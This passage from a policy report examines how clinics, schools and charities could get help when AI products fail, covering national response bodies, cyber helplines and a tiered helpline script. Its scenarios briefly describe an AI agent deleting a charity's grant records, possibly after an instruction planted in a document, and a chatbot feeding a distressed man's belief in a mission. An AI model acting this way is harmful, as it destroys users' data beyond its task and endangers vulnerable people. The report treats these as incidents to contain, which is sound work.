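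The newest federal body, the "Super Intelligence Force", has a broader brief. President Trump announced the task force in October 2026 to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). On November 12 it discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Such attacks are a different problem from AI products that fail their owners. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse, deals with software vulnerabilities.

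A few large suppliers help customers directly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a team that helps customers investigate and recover from security incidents in what they built, rather than in Amazon's own systems. Google has staff who manage crises involving its generative AI products. The AWS team shows that a supplier can help with a problem it didn't cause. But the team handles security incidents, and the clinic is not an AWS customer, although its vendor may be.

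### Response bodies in other countries

Most other governments have similar gaps. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of how ready 24 countries were for risks from the most advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of the countries, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found clear gaps in emergency response and in learning from incidents afterwards. It may have missed unpublicised government services, but these would be of little use to a clinic that didn't know about them.

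Official bodies tend to be institutes that study AI models or teams that deal with cyberattacks. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models, while the National Cyber Security Centre responds to serious cyber incidents. In the EU, the AI Office receives developers' reports of serious incidents, and national response teams handle attacks. The Japan AI Safety Institute writes guidance on AI incidents. Japan may be the closest to having an AI response center, because the institute's parent body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency, also runs an advice desk where the public can ask about computer viruses and scams.

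China and India have built on their existing cyber systems. In 2025 China opened a telephone line, 12387, for reports of cybersecurity incidents. Since 2022 India's national response team, CERT-In, has required organizations to report cyber incidents within six hours, and its list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. A government can easily bring AI into an existing system this way, since India only had to add an item to a list. But the item covers attacks and suspicious activity, so a clinic in Delhi would have no duty to report the advice about ibuprofen and no particular reason to expect help with it.

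### What a panel of experts would build first

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Irregular, the think tank RAND and other organizations published *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), which ranks AI security projects. Response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness. An ISAC for AI came seventh for importance but scored very poorly on cost-effectiveness.

Five interviews with experts informed a first list of 60 projects, which eventually became 68. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and the researchers counted existing efforts with the same aim. They then calculated each project's cost-effectiveness as follows:

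*cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))*

The last term assumes that a new project would share the credit equally with those already under way. Playbooks scored 11.5 for importance and 1.00 for cost-effectiveness, while the ISAC scored 37.89 and 0.08, so the formula's denominator must have been about 40 times larger for the ISAC. The experts evidently thought the ISAC more valuable than playbooks, but the effort required, the number of competing projects, or both greatly lowered its cost-effectiveness score.

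The ranking is fragile. Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings of 1 to 5 into -10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a top rating counts ten times as much as the next one down. An average of 11.5 is impossible unless at least one person gave playbooks the top rating. If that person had chosen 4 instead of 5, the average would have fallen to about 5, and playbooks would have dropped from fourth place in the raw scores to eleventh or lower. (They are third in the published list because the researchers moved a higher-scoring project to the list of important ones.)

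The participants were specialists in cybersecurity, AI policy and national security, and the subject was security, so the ranking is weak evidence about what a clinic needs. But the case for playbooks doesn't depend on the ranking, because whoever answers the nurse's call needs a tested list of questions and instructions. Gekker and colleagues recommend writing separate playbooks for AI providers, deployers and regulators, and testing them in exercises before wide adoption. A playbook for malfunctions at small deployers would take little work to write and would be useful under any of the four designs below.

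### Widening the existing response teams

Existing teams have telephones, trained staff and contacts at many technology companies, and practitioners think that most of their methods still work. Robert Saul, who runs the AWS team, described AI incident response at the NIST workshop as the same planning cycle applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, agreed that the usual steps apply but listed four places where they crack:

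- Detection may depend on signs in the model's reasoning.
- Containment means limiting what an agent is authorized to do, where responders would once have isolated part of a network.
- Recovery has to produce evidence for whoever oversees the system, as well as a repair.
- Investigation fails if nobody saved enough beforehand to reproduce the event.

All four are problems that a good response team could learn to handle.

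Widening the teams' scope would also solve a problem at intake. A team that accepts only attacks has to partly diagnose an incident before it knows whether to help. Attacks also overlap with other kinds of incident. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, points out that misuse becomes a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. A receptionist should not have to work out whether an incident was an attack before someone advises them to switch the product off.

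CISA's weak point is capacity. More than a thousand people have left the agency, including many of its AI security experts, according to Cybersecurity Dive, although Andersen says it is ready for its new work. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). CISA has also been missing from public discussion of the new task force, and experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) think this could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure operators. An agency this stretched would probably give low priority to a failure in a clinic's booking assistant.

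Supporters could reply that the problem is limited to one country and that a future government could reverse the cuts. They could also note that not all of CERT/CC's early telephone staff needed a background in security. But someone would still have to recruit experts to support such staff. A specialist in intrusions may spend days looking for an intruder when the failure was caused by two leaflets and a new model.

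### Founding a separate AI center

A new center could focus on malfunctions from the start, rather than adding them to the work of a team built to respond to attacks. Its staff could include people who understand how models fail, and it could judge its success by how many callers it helped. Callers might also be franker with it than with a government agency, because a clinic manager who has just put patients at risk may hesitate to call an office that shares a building with a regulator.

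The case for an AI response center assumes that people would call and vendors would cooperate, but neither is certain. A clinic might never hear of the center. A vendor could refuse to hand over its hidden instructions or logs, and then the center would know little more about the cause than the manager does. A new body can also add to confusion, and existing teams might resist it as they resisted EuroCERT.

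First aid doesn't depend on the vendor. The center could talk the manager through it before the vendor had answered an email, and first aid would also have protected the most patients. Like CERT/CC, an AI center could start small inside an existing institute. If almost nobody called, the host could close it after a year and lose little. This argument gives less support to a large center, because the work that requires scale, such as diagnosis and warnings, also requires the vendors' help.

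### Relying on sector bodies

Deciding whether an AI system has caused harm often takes more knowledge of the field than of AI. A health body would have someone who knows about drugs such as warfarin, and a bar association's ethics line can tell a lawyer to alert the judge immediately. Organizations in the same field also tend to buy the same products. If 300 clinics use a booking assistant, their sector body is well placed to notice when a second clinic complains and to warn the other 298.

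A fault in a model can affect several sectors, so a health body and a retailers' association could each receive complaints about the same model without connecting them. Many small deployers also have no suitable sector body, or have not joined it. Existing sector centers concentrate on cyberattacks. For example, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC to explore how AI can improve the cyber defenses of state and local governments. The pilot is sensible, but it treats AI as a tool for defenders, not as a product that might fail when a school uses it.

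Another proposal is to designate AI as its own critical infrastructure sector. A report described in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) urges the US government to do this, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would bring federal services to the companies that run models and data centers. Clinics would not be members of the sector, but they would benefit indirectly, because an outage at one of these companies could affect thousands of them.

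The best answer to the problem of shared models is for sector bodies to pass their cases to a central team that compares them by model and version. The AI-ISAC could do this if it opens, but its planned remit is "AI-security threat information", which doesn't cover failures such as wrong prices at a shop. Somebody would first have to widen that remit. The sector bodies would also have to record which model was involved, which their members often don't know.

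### Requiring developers and vendors to answer

The companies behind a product have the logs and can repair it, so a law could require them to answer urgent calls from deployers. At PocketOS, such a law would have addressed the longest part of the delay, the wait for someone at Railway who could help. It would also place the work on the companies that sell the products, and it might encourage them to make fewer changes without telling customers.

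The main objection is that a company would be investigating itself. The clinic's vendor honestly reported that twenty tests had found nothing wrong, but a less honest vendor could send the same message without running any. A company that fears a lawsuit may have its lawyers write every reply. Size is also a problem, because a vendor with five employees cannot have someone on duty every night, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users would probably answer most calls with a chatbot.

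A narrower duty would meet some of these objections. The law could require a vendor to acknowledge an urgent report within a few hours, preserve the records, say whether the model had changed recently, and tell other customers about a confirmed danger. Whether the vendor did so is mostly a question of fact that an outsider could check later. Small vendors could share an out-of-hours service. The duty would do less for someone using a free chatbot at home, because an enormous number of other people would still be contacting the same developer.

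The most detailed proposal for legal duties has a very different purpose, countering threats to national security. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, borrows from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose such a threat. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security training carry out a cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt.

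The developer would then have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model to find the cause, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. These are much stronger powers than CERT/CC ever had. But Ortega limits the scheme to the most extreme threats, those that could kill thousands of people. Developers owe their duties to the government, and deployers get no right to help. Ortega notes that consumers and companies building on a model may also need a way to report incidents, because developers alone could miss some.

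Ortega's definition of an incident would work well on a much smaller scale. Suppose the clinic's vendor had to state in writing that the assistant never gives advice on combining medicines without involving a nurse. The first reply about ibuprofen would then be an incident, whether or not the patient bled, and the vendor could not dismiss it as intended behavior. The clinic could report the broken promise without knowing anything about the model. A vendor might respond by promising very little, but a buyer could see that before signing.

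An independent center and a duty on vendors to answer would each make up for the other's main weakness. The center could provide immediate help while the vendor looked for the cause, and could check whether the vendor's account made sense. The duty would give the center access to records that it could otherwise only request. A government could try this cheaply before passing a law by asking an existing team such as AISIRT to take reports of malfunctions from clinics for a year, with a few vendors agreeing in advance to answer its calls.

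## How can help reach organizations without experts?

A center can't help a clinic that has never heard of it, however good its vendor contacts are. Several countries already help small organizations after cyberattacks, and some of their methods would work just as well after an AI failure. However, their records show that few small businesses call for help.

### National services for victims of cyberattacks

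In France, a shop owner with a hacked email account can open the website 17Cyber at any hour. The owner answers questions that narrow the problem to one of 51 types, then gets instructions for it. Depending on the answers, the site can also connect the owner to a police officer by chat or to a nearby repair firm. The public body behind the platform Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr launched 17Cyber in December 2024 with France's two national police forces. The advice is free, but repair firms set their own prices.

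Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr's *Rapport d’activité 2025* counts 504,810 requests for help in 2025, including 33,012 from organizations. According to Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr's leaflet *Assistance et prévention en cybersécurité* (2019), which now carries 2025 figures, a listed firm answered 87% of the requests from businesses and local authorities within an hour. That is impressive given that PocketOS waited about two days for the right person at Railway, but the figure doesn't show whether the firm fixed the problem. Of the users who rated the online service, 84.2% were positive, but nobody seems to have measured how many got their accounts or data back.

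About 3 in every 1,000 French businesses and associations used the service in 2025, compared with 141 in every 1,000 local authorities. Their use was low even though the platform's staff put a leaflet in a magazine for 190,000 postal workers, sent a poster to 15,000 newsagents and, with partners, had equipped 3,000 digital help centers with training kits. Most businesses probably had no serious incident that year, so the low figure doesn't prove that those in trouble failed to call. As a rough guide to demand, an AI helpline used at the same rate in a region with 100,000 small organizations would get about 300 requests a year, or six a week.

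A business that needs to talk to someone can contact one of 15 regional response teams, which give free first-level help to small and mid-sized companies, local authorities and associations. An operator records the symptoms, identifies the type of incident and chooses a plan. The team then helps directly, finds a local firm for heavier work, and explains how to file a police complaint and notify the data protection authority. It closes the case when the victim is working normally again. In April 2025, Cybermalveillance.gouv.fr (2025) announced the first agreements to bring regional teams into 17Cyber, and five teams had joined by the end of the year.

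CSIRT territoriaux, the teams' joint report for 2024, counts 658 incidents, or about 44 per team. Simple incidents took two or three working days, while ransomware incidents took weeks or months. Brittany's team received more than 300 calls in a year and handled 114 incidents, according to Région Bretagne (2024). The joint report's main success story is a Breton company with 300 employees that restarted 15 days after an attack encrypted all its data and left no clean backup. Nobody knows how long the company would have taken alone.

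In a different project, in April 2024, the regional teams scanned 25,000 web domains belonging to French public bodies and found 186 bodies with critical flaws in their equipment. By late June, after the teams followed up, a quarter of the flaws were gone. Some of the rest may have been hard to fix, but the result suggests that warnings often achieve little when the recipient has nobody to act on them.

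In Germany, a small business can contact a trained local helper, called a "digital first-aider", who assesses the problem by telephone or email and recommends first steps. Harder cases move along what the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) calls a digital rescue chain, from first-aiders to incident practitioners, incident experts and certified security firms. According to BSI's *Questions about Qualification and Registration as a Digital First-Aider*, first-aiders take a free online course and may volunteer their time. Practitioners also need some experience, a two-day course that covers how to behave on the telephone, and an exam (BSI, 2023).

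The German helpers also file the incident reports, using the portal described in BSI's *Fragen zum Melde- und Informationsportal (MIP)*. An AI helpline could sensibly divide the work the same way, because the caller gets help and the statistics come from someone who knows which details matter.

Under Japan's service, an approved company monitors a small firm's network or computers for a fixed fee, which also covers simple cyber insurance. When the equipment detects trouble, the company sends a local technician or helps remotely. In one case described by IPA, the government agency that runs the scheme, monitoring equipment picked up suspicious traffic, so the customer did not have to recognize the problem or decide whether to call for help. A technician working remotely had the computer disconnected from the network and removed six pieces of malware.

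MHLW, Japan's health ministry, lists sample prices of 750 yen a month per computer for monitoring software and 125,600 yen in the first year, including installation, for a device that monitors a network of up to 20 machines. About 9,200 firms have signed up since fiscal 2021, according to IPA's *サイバーセキュリティお助け隊サービス（新類型）実証事業 「企画競争」説明資料（事業者向け）* (2026). The document also invites companies to pilot a larger package with consulting and training. Monitoring would be the hard part for AI, because a network monitor can detect a virus contacting its owner but can't detect that a booking assistant has given a patient bad advice about ibuprofen.

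Australia has the most personal service, a free helpline run by the charity IDCARE for businesses with up to 19 full-time employees, including sole traders. An adviser gives practical steps, can help clean an infected device, manages the case until recovery and offers mental health support. But the line is open only on weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. IDCARE's *Small Business Cyber Resilience Service* (2024) tells anyone in the middle of an attack to first call a national cyber hotline, which then offers a referral. The dental practice's assistant failed on a Friday evening, so the practice manager would have had to wait until Monday to reach IDCARE.

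| Service | Who qualifies | Price | Use | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17Cyber, France | Victims of a cyber offense, except critical and closely regulated bodies | Advice free; repair firms charge | 504,810 requests in 2025 | 84.2% positive ratings |
| Regional teams, France | Small and mid-sized firms, local authorities, associations | Free | 658 incidents in 2024 | Individual cases |
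| BSI network, Germany | Small firms and individuals | First-aiders may volunteer; firms charge | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fixed-price service, Japan | Small and medium-sized firms | From about 750 yen per computer per month | About 9,200 firms since fiscal 2021; callouts unknown | Individual cases |
| IDCARE, Australia | Firms with up to 19 employees | Free | Unknown | Testimonials |

The French and Japanese services were active in 2026. IDCARE still offers the Australian service, whose current grant runs to March 2027 (*Services for sole traders and small businesses*). There is little evidence that the German network is active. *BCM und BIA auf dem Weg zur NIS2* (Karls, 2026), a consultant's presentation from May, lists the speaker as one of the network's incident experts but doesn't show that anyone is calling the network.

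Britain links emergency help to prevention. Firms with a Cyber Essentials certificate, which shows that they have basic protections, can call a 24-hour emergency line, according to a ministerial letter by Lloyd, McDougall and Horne (2025). The letter also says that certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Careful firms are more likely to get certified, so the certificate probably explains only part of this difference. The UK government's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announces a 75% discount for small and medium-sized businesses. This should give more of them access to the helpline, but the businesses that most need it are probably those that never got certified.

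The main obstacle to using these services for AI is their scope. 17Cyber helps people only if they are victims of an offense, and nobody committed one when the clinic's assistant recommended ibuprofen. But response services don't have to be limited to offenses. In May 2026, 26 of the incidents that French health organizations reported to their sector's response team, about half of the month's total, involved no malice, according to CERT Santé's *Indicateur sur l’origine des incidents déclarés pour le mois de mai* (2026). They included software bugs, power cuts and lost telephone links. A team that already deals with a faulty prescription program could handle a faulty chatbot without changing its rules much.

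### Students and volunteers

Cybersecurity clinics at American universities resemble legal clinics at law schools. Students work under supervision for a local charity, small town or hospital, usually for a term and at no charge. Clients typically apply before the term starts. The students interview the staff, look for weaknesses, and give the client a list of improvements and perhaps a response plan. The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics, founded in 2021, connects these programs.

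A team of students could do an excellent job of helping a clinic manager list the AI tools in use, question the vendors and practice switching off the booking assistant. They would be much less help in an emergency, because each student clinic can take only a few clients at a time and the students may be away if a school's chatbot fails in July.

States such as Michigan, Ohio, Wisconsin and Texas have organized volunteer corps for emergencies. Their members are mostly security professionals with other jobs. A victim asks a state office for help, and the office decides whether to send a team, so volunteers usually hear only about incidents that someone else has judged serious. Michigan's corps could originally deploy only after the governor declared an emergency. A 2017 law removed that condition and lets the corps help businesses and nonprofits as well as public bodies. The Texas and Ohio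 corps concentrate on public bodies and essential services, which would exclude most shops. Comparable figures on caseloads and results are scarce for both the clinics and the corps.

American owners may also struggle to find these programs. *Introducing the New Small Business Cybersecurity Support Program Finder* (Eliot, 2026) presents an online tool from NIST meant to help. It should be useful to an owner who is planning ahead, but few people will browse a directory while they are dealing with an AI failure.

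A British pilot, the Cybersecurity Communities of Support, puts small firms into small groups with volunteer practitioners before anything goes wrong, so that members can build trust and get practical help quickly (Infosecurity Magazine's *CyCOS Project Expands to Support UK SMEs as CIISec Takes Over*). The project began in late 2023, when academics from three universities studied gaps in the cybersecurity guidance for small firms, and later grew into a pilot with two groups. An owner is more likely to admit an embarrassing AI mistake to someone they have already met, but each group reaches only a few firms.

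### IT providers and insurers

Many small organizations already pay a managed service provider to look after their computers, accounts and backups, usually for a monthly fee per employee or device. When a computer stops working, an employee calls the provider's help desk. A technician tries the common fixes, and a senior engineer or the software's vendor takes over if these don't work. The provider often knows which products the customer uses and holds the administrator passwords.

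IT providers are probably the best way to reach small deployers. A technician who learns how to switch off an AI agent, revoke its access and save its records can do this for dozens of customers, and those customers don't need to know that an AI response center exists. The center could train these technicians and take their harder cases.

Getting help through IT providers has two drawbacks. The provider may have sold the failed product, which would give it a reason to blame how the customer used it. A provider can also spread a failure to its customers. In July 2021 criminals attacked Kaseya, whose software many IT providers use to manage their customers' machines, and ransomware reached up to 1,500 businesses. Organizations without a provider, including many shops and small charities, would need another source of help.

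Cyber insurance is the other common private route. A policyholder calls the insurer's hotline, and the insurer or a law firm brings in companies from an approved panel, generally at rates agreed in advance. The policy pays for covered work above the deductible. *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) found that insurers steer work toward their panels, that lawyers often direct the technical investigators, and that a fairly small number of firms get much of the work.

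An insurer's panel of investigation firms is a big advantage for a clinic that has never hired an investigator, because somebody has already checked the firms and negotiated the price. But the insurer also wants to limit what it pays, and a lawyer may discourage written findings that an opponent could demand in court, in which case other clinics would learn nothing from the case.

The insurer may also refuse an AI case. Cyber policies usually cover security failures or attacks, and the clinic had neither. An injured patient's claim would more likely fall under the clinic's general or professional liability insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, which drafts forms for the industry. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several types of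 professional and management liability. Other insurers, including Coalition and AXA XL, have instead added wording to cyber policies that explicitly covers some AI-related events.

Some 2026 policies exclude AI losses and others cover part of them, and the type of policy matters as much as the insurer. A manager should ask the broker in writing whether the policy would pay if an AI product harmed someone when no attack was involved, and whether the hotline would take the call. The second question is easy to overlook, but a policy might eventually pay an injured patient's claim without offering any help during the incident.

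### What poison control centers settle by telephone

A parent whose child has swallowed dishwasher detergent has much the same problem as the clinic manager. Something has gone wrong with a product the parent doesn't understand, and the problem may be trivial or urgent. In the United States, the parent can call one free number at any hour to reach one of more than 50 poison centers. A specialist, usually a nurse or pharmacist, asks what the child swallowed, how much and when, and checks the product in a database. The specialist then tells the parent whether to stay at home, watch for particular symptoms or go to the hospital, and often calls back later to check on the child. A medical toxicologist is available for difficult cases.

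Poison centers handle about two million human exposures a year. They manage roughly two-thirds of these without a visit to a health facility, usually while the person stays at home. Many of these callers would have stayed at home anyway, so not every call prevented a hospital visit. Better evidence comes from a natural experiment in California, where callers from one area lost direct access to their poison center. Phillips and colleagues (1998) found in *The Costs and Outcomes of Restricting Public Access to Poison Control Centers* that callers who could not get through used more emergency care.

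An AI helpline shouldn't expect to match poison centers, which settle two-thirds of their calls, because an AI product varies more between users than detergent does. Two clinics with the same booking assistant may have different documents, settings and model versions. But the helpline could still make a caller safe without finding the cause, just as a poison specialist can help a parent without explaining the chemistry.

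Europe's poison centers use a system that could also help identify AI products. In the EU, the label of a hazardous household product carries a 16-character code, which a poison center can use to look up the confidential recipe the manufacturer has filed. An AI product could display a similar code on its control panel. A helper would enter it to see the vendor, the model and version, the date of the last change, and a phone number staffed at night. The manager would only need to read out the code, and the vendor wouldn't have to publish its hidden instructions. Somebody would have to keep the records current, which is harder for software than for detergent because software can change every week.

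### An AI helpline in three tiers

The services above mostly let someone with modest training handle the first conversation and pass on what they can't settle. An AI version could divide the work like this:

| Who handles it | What they can settle | When they need someone else |
|---|---|---|
| A generalist with a script | Immediate danger, switching off, saving records, finding the people affected, simple causes such as an outdated document | The danger is unclear, an attacker may be involved, or the caller wants to turn the product back on without knowing the cause |
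| A specialist, such as a pharmacist, security responder or AI engineer | Whether the answers were dangerous, whether someone attacked the system, whether a saved conversation fails again | The answer lies in records that only a company holds, or the repair needs a change to its software |
| The vendor, hosting company or developer | Looking up logs, restoring backups, changing instructions or models, warning every customer | The company doesn't know who was harmed, or one of its own suppliers must act |

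The generalist should keep the case open until the caller is safe and working again, even when other people do most of the technical work. Otherwise the clinic manager will have to explain the ibuprofen problem to a pharmacist, then an engineer, then the vendor, and chase each of them for an answer.

A first script could fit on a card:

1. Is anyone hurt, or could anyone be hurt today? If so, call the emergency service, doctor or crisis line before doing anything else.
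2. Is the system still running? Stay on the line while the caller stops it.
3. What can it read, change or send without asking a person?
4. Who else may have had the same answer or lost the same records?
5. What is on the screen now? Ask for a photograph, and ask the caller not to delete anything.
6. What has changed recently, such as a document, a setting or an update?
7. Who sells it? Offer to contact the company while the caller deals with the people affected.
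8. When should we call you back?

The order of the questions matters. If the helper first asks which product is involved, as an engineer naturally would, the caller can spend ten minutes looking for a model number while patients go on using the assistant.

### Three test calls

On Tuesday morning, a primary school's office manager calls the generalist. The AI assistant on the school's website has told a parent that Thursday's lunch contains no nuts, but the cook says it does contain nuts. The generalist stays on the line while the manager switches the assistant off, then asks who else may have seen the answer. The manager can't tell quickly, so the school sends a correction to every family and the cook checks the list of children with allergies.

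The generalist then asks what the assistant uses to answer questions about food, and the manager finds last term's menu among the uploaded files. The old menu is probably the cause, but the assistant might have made up the answer even with the right one, so replacing the file doesn't show that the assistant is safe. The generalist suggests leaving it off for questions about allergies, permanently if possible. The whole call takes half an hour. Most schools would do better to give parents the cook's telephone number for these questions. If the school insists on letting the assistant answer them again, an AI engineer should replay the conversation with the new menu, and the vendor should explain what the assistant does when a menu has no information about nuts.

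Suppose a charity's director asks an AI agent to tidy a shared drive, and a folder of grant records disappears. The generalist has the director stop the agent and disconnect it from the drive, because closing the chat window may not end a running task. Then they check the trash, where Google Drive, for instance, keeps deleted files for 30 days. If the folder is there, the director can restore it in a few minutes.

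If the agent also emptied the trash, an administrator of an organization's Google account can usually recover the files for another 25 days. The charity's IT provider may have the necessary access, or a specialist can guide the director through the recovery. After that, only the hosting company can say whether another copy exists. At PocketOS, another copy existed even though the screen suggested otherwise. The helper should therefore ask a named person at the company rather than rely on its documentation.

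Even after the folder is recovered, the charity may not know why the agent deleted it. The director's request may have been vague, or a document on the drive may have contained an attacker's instruction. A security responder should check for such an instruction before anyone reconnects the agent. The French regional teams give similar advice about intrusions, where their biggest worry is that an incomplete repair will let the attacker return. Until the check is done, the charity's staff can tidy the folders themselves.

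**A user in distress.** A man who has hardly slept for four days calls late at night. He says that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission and that his family wants to stop him. The generalist should not investigate the software yet or argue about whether the chatbot is conscious. Following the script, the generalist asks directly whether he is thinking of killing himself or hurting anyone, and whether somebody he trusts can be with him. Asking about suicide does not plant the idea. If he is in immediate danger, the generalist calls the emergency services. Otherwise, the generalist offers to bring a crisis counselor onto the line and stays until the two are talking.

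The specialist needed here is a mental health professional, and an AI engineer can add little that night. The next day the helper can call back and, if he agrees, help him or a relative save the conversations and report them to the developer. Only the developer can examine why its safeguards failed, and it may have to change them for all users. The caller should not have to wait for that or take an interest in it.

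The school mostly needed common sense, the charity might need a hosting company, and the man needed a counselor. A generalist could make a good start on all three calls without knowing how a language model works. But the script would have to be very clear about the man's call, because a helper who treats it as a software problem could harm him.

### Where the tiers fail

The design depends most on the vendors at the end of the chain, and they can fail completely. In August 2024, attackers hit Octave, a French company whose online software handled orders, stock and billing for 80 to 90 small and mid-sized retailers. Most of the retailers immediately lost the use of the software. Octave's systems took two to three months to return, and the company went into liquidation in March 2025. The regional response teams concluded that in such a case the response happens at the vendor. A good helper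 could have shown a retailer how to take orders on paper, but no helpline could have restored its stock records while Octave's systems were down.

Outsiders can still help by relaxing deadlines, as another French case shows. In December 2023 ransomware struck Coaxis, which hosted software for accountants. While Coaxis restored its systems, the agency that collects social security contributions tolerated late filings until January. This helped some accountants more than technical advice would have. An AI center should therefore know which regulators, banks and tax offices can postpone a deadline, and be ready to ask on behalf of all affected customers at once.

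Some callers have no vendor to escalate to. A person using a free chatbot may reach only an automated support page, and the help center has no contract to invoke either. Agreements with the largest developers would help, but the developers would want some assurance that the center had already sorted the calls and wasn't just forwarding them faster to an overloaded support inbox.

A generalist will also misjudge some calls. A caller who says "the chatbot got a dose wrong" may be describing a typing error on a poster or a danger to fifty patients, and may sound equally calm either way. Poison specialists reduce this risk by calling callers back. An AI center could do the same, and have a specialist review a sample of the calls that generalists closed alone. If the reviewer keeps finding missed dangers, the center should change the script or send more of those calls to a specialist.

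None of this helps an organization that doesn't notice the failure. The center would have to contact it, and the French regional teams report that victims don't always trust their unsolicited calls. A stranger who calls a clinic and tells it to switch off its booking system sounds like a scammer. The warning would work better coming from the clinic's IT provider or professional association, whose number the manager already has.

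## Who would staff the response?

The school, the charity and the man who had hardly slept could all start with the same generalist, but each might then need a different specialist. A center would also need enough staff to answer calls at night and when a popular product fails everywhere at once.

### Which skills are scarce

The table lists five skills a response center needs, roughly from the easiest to find to the hardest.

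| Skill | What it is for | Where to look | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Following the script, spotting danger, keeping the case open | Help desks, nurse lines, poison centers | Good, since a short course may be enough |
| Care for distressed callers | Judging the risk of suicide, calming a frightened parent | Crisis lines, by prior agreement | Easier to borrow than to hire |
| Law | Reporting duties, patients' privacy, vendors' contracts | A law firm on call, bar associations | Many lawyers, probably few who know AI products |
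| Security forensics | Finding out whether an attacker was involved | Security firms, national response teams | Limited |
| Testing AI systems | Replaying conversations, comparing model versions | Vendors, universities, AI security teams | Scarce |

Security workforce surveys don't count nurses, counselors or lawyers, so the first three ratings are guesses. The last two have better evidence. In ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 cybersecurity workers, 41% named AI as a skill their teams need, more than named any other, and 22% named digital forensics and incident response. But "AI skills" can mean using AI to catch intruders, which does little to prepare someone to investigate an AI failure, such as a booking assistant recommending ibuprofen.

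The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* found that among security firms that had tried to recruit, only 15% had hired anyone with AI skills. The survey dates from 2024, and some of these firms may not have wanted such people. But recruiters said that few candidates had long experience with AI and that some exaggerated what they had. The work is still so new that ISC2 has set up a coalition to map out careers in AI security, according to Poireault's *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (2026).

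A center can't count on borrowing these people from large organizations. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 specialists in auditing, security, privacy and related fields. Only 43% were highly confident that their organization could investigate and explain a serious AI incident, and 56% did not know how quickly it could halt an AI system.

Security staff in general may be getting easier to hire. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US job postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Only about 8,500 of them (3.6%) were for response roles. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) notes an especially large fall in leadership positions. Postings don't measure how many people are available, but a center hiring now should face less competition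 than a year ago.

Training bodies now say the shortage is of skills rather than people. In SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the right skills. SANS, ISC2 and ISACA all sell training or certificates, so they have some reason to find skills gaps, but British government figures also support the claim. The estimated annual shortfall of security workers fell from 11,100 in the 2023 report to 3,800 in the 2025 report, while more security firms reported technical gaps among their employees than in 2021.

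Beginners have fewer ways into cybersecurity. In Britain, entry-level candidates fell from 25% of employers' demand in 2022 to 17% in 2024, and some employers expect AI to take over the routine work on which juniors used to learn. New graduates also tend to be weakest in incident response, the skill a response center would need. Security professionals named it as graduates' most common skill gap (43%), according to ISACA's *Cybersecurity staffing challenges persist with adaptability and soft skills in high demand* (2025).

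Working on a helpline could be a good first job if someone experienced reviews the calls, but it could also be hard to stay in. In ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), 66% of security professionals said their role was more stressful than five years ago, and most of them don't take calls from people in a mental health crisis. A center should plan for short night shifts and give staff someone to talk to afterwards.

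### What happened to CISA's staff

A government agency can lose people much faster than it replaces them. By June 2025, CISA had lost roughly 1,000 employees, nearly a third of its workforce (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). Its acting director, Nick Andersen, later planned to hire about 300 people. In September 2026, around 250 prospective employees were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all 300 join and nobody else leaves, they will replace less than a third of those who left.

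Andersen is giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. This should help small organizations, because a school or a town is more likely to meet a regional adviser than anyone at headquarters. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Senator Warner has asked whether workforce cuts at the cyber agency had already weakened its support for states.

Headcount also doesn't measure what the departing staff knew. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked the government's auditors in August to examine the effects of the cuts, because little is known about how CISA has replaced the lost knowledge. Those who left include David Stern, the driving force behind a program that warns organizations about ransomware. A small AI team would be even more vulnerable to a single departure, so at least two people should know whom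 to call at each major vendor.

Someone who tells a clinic how to switch off a booking assistant doesn't need access to classified information. The wait for security clearance is therefore a reason to keep an AI helpline out of a national security agency, or at least to give its staff separate hiring rules.

### How many people would it take?

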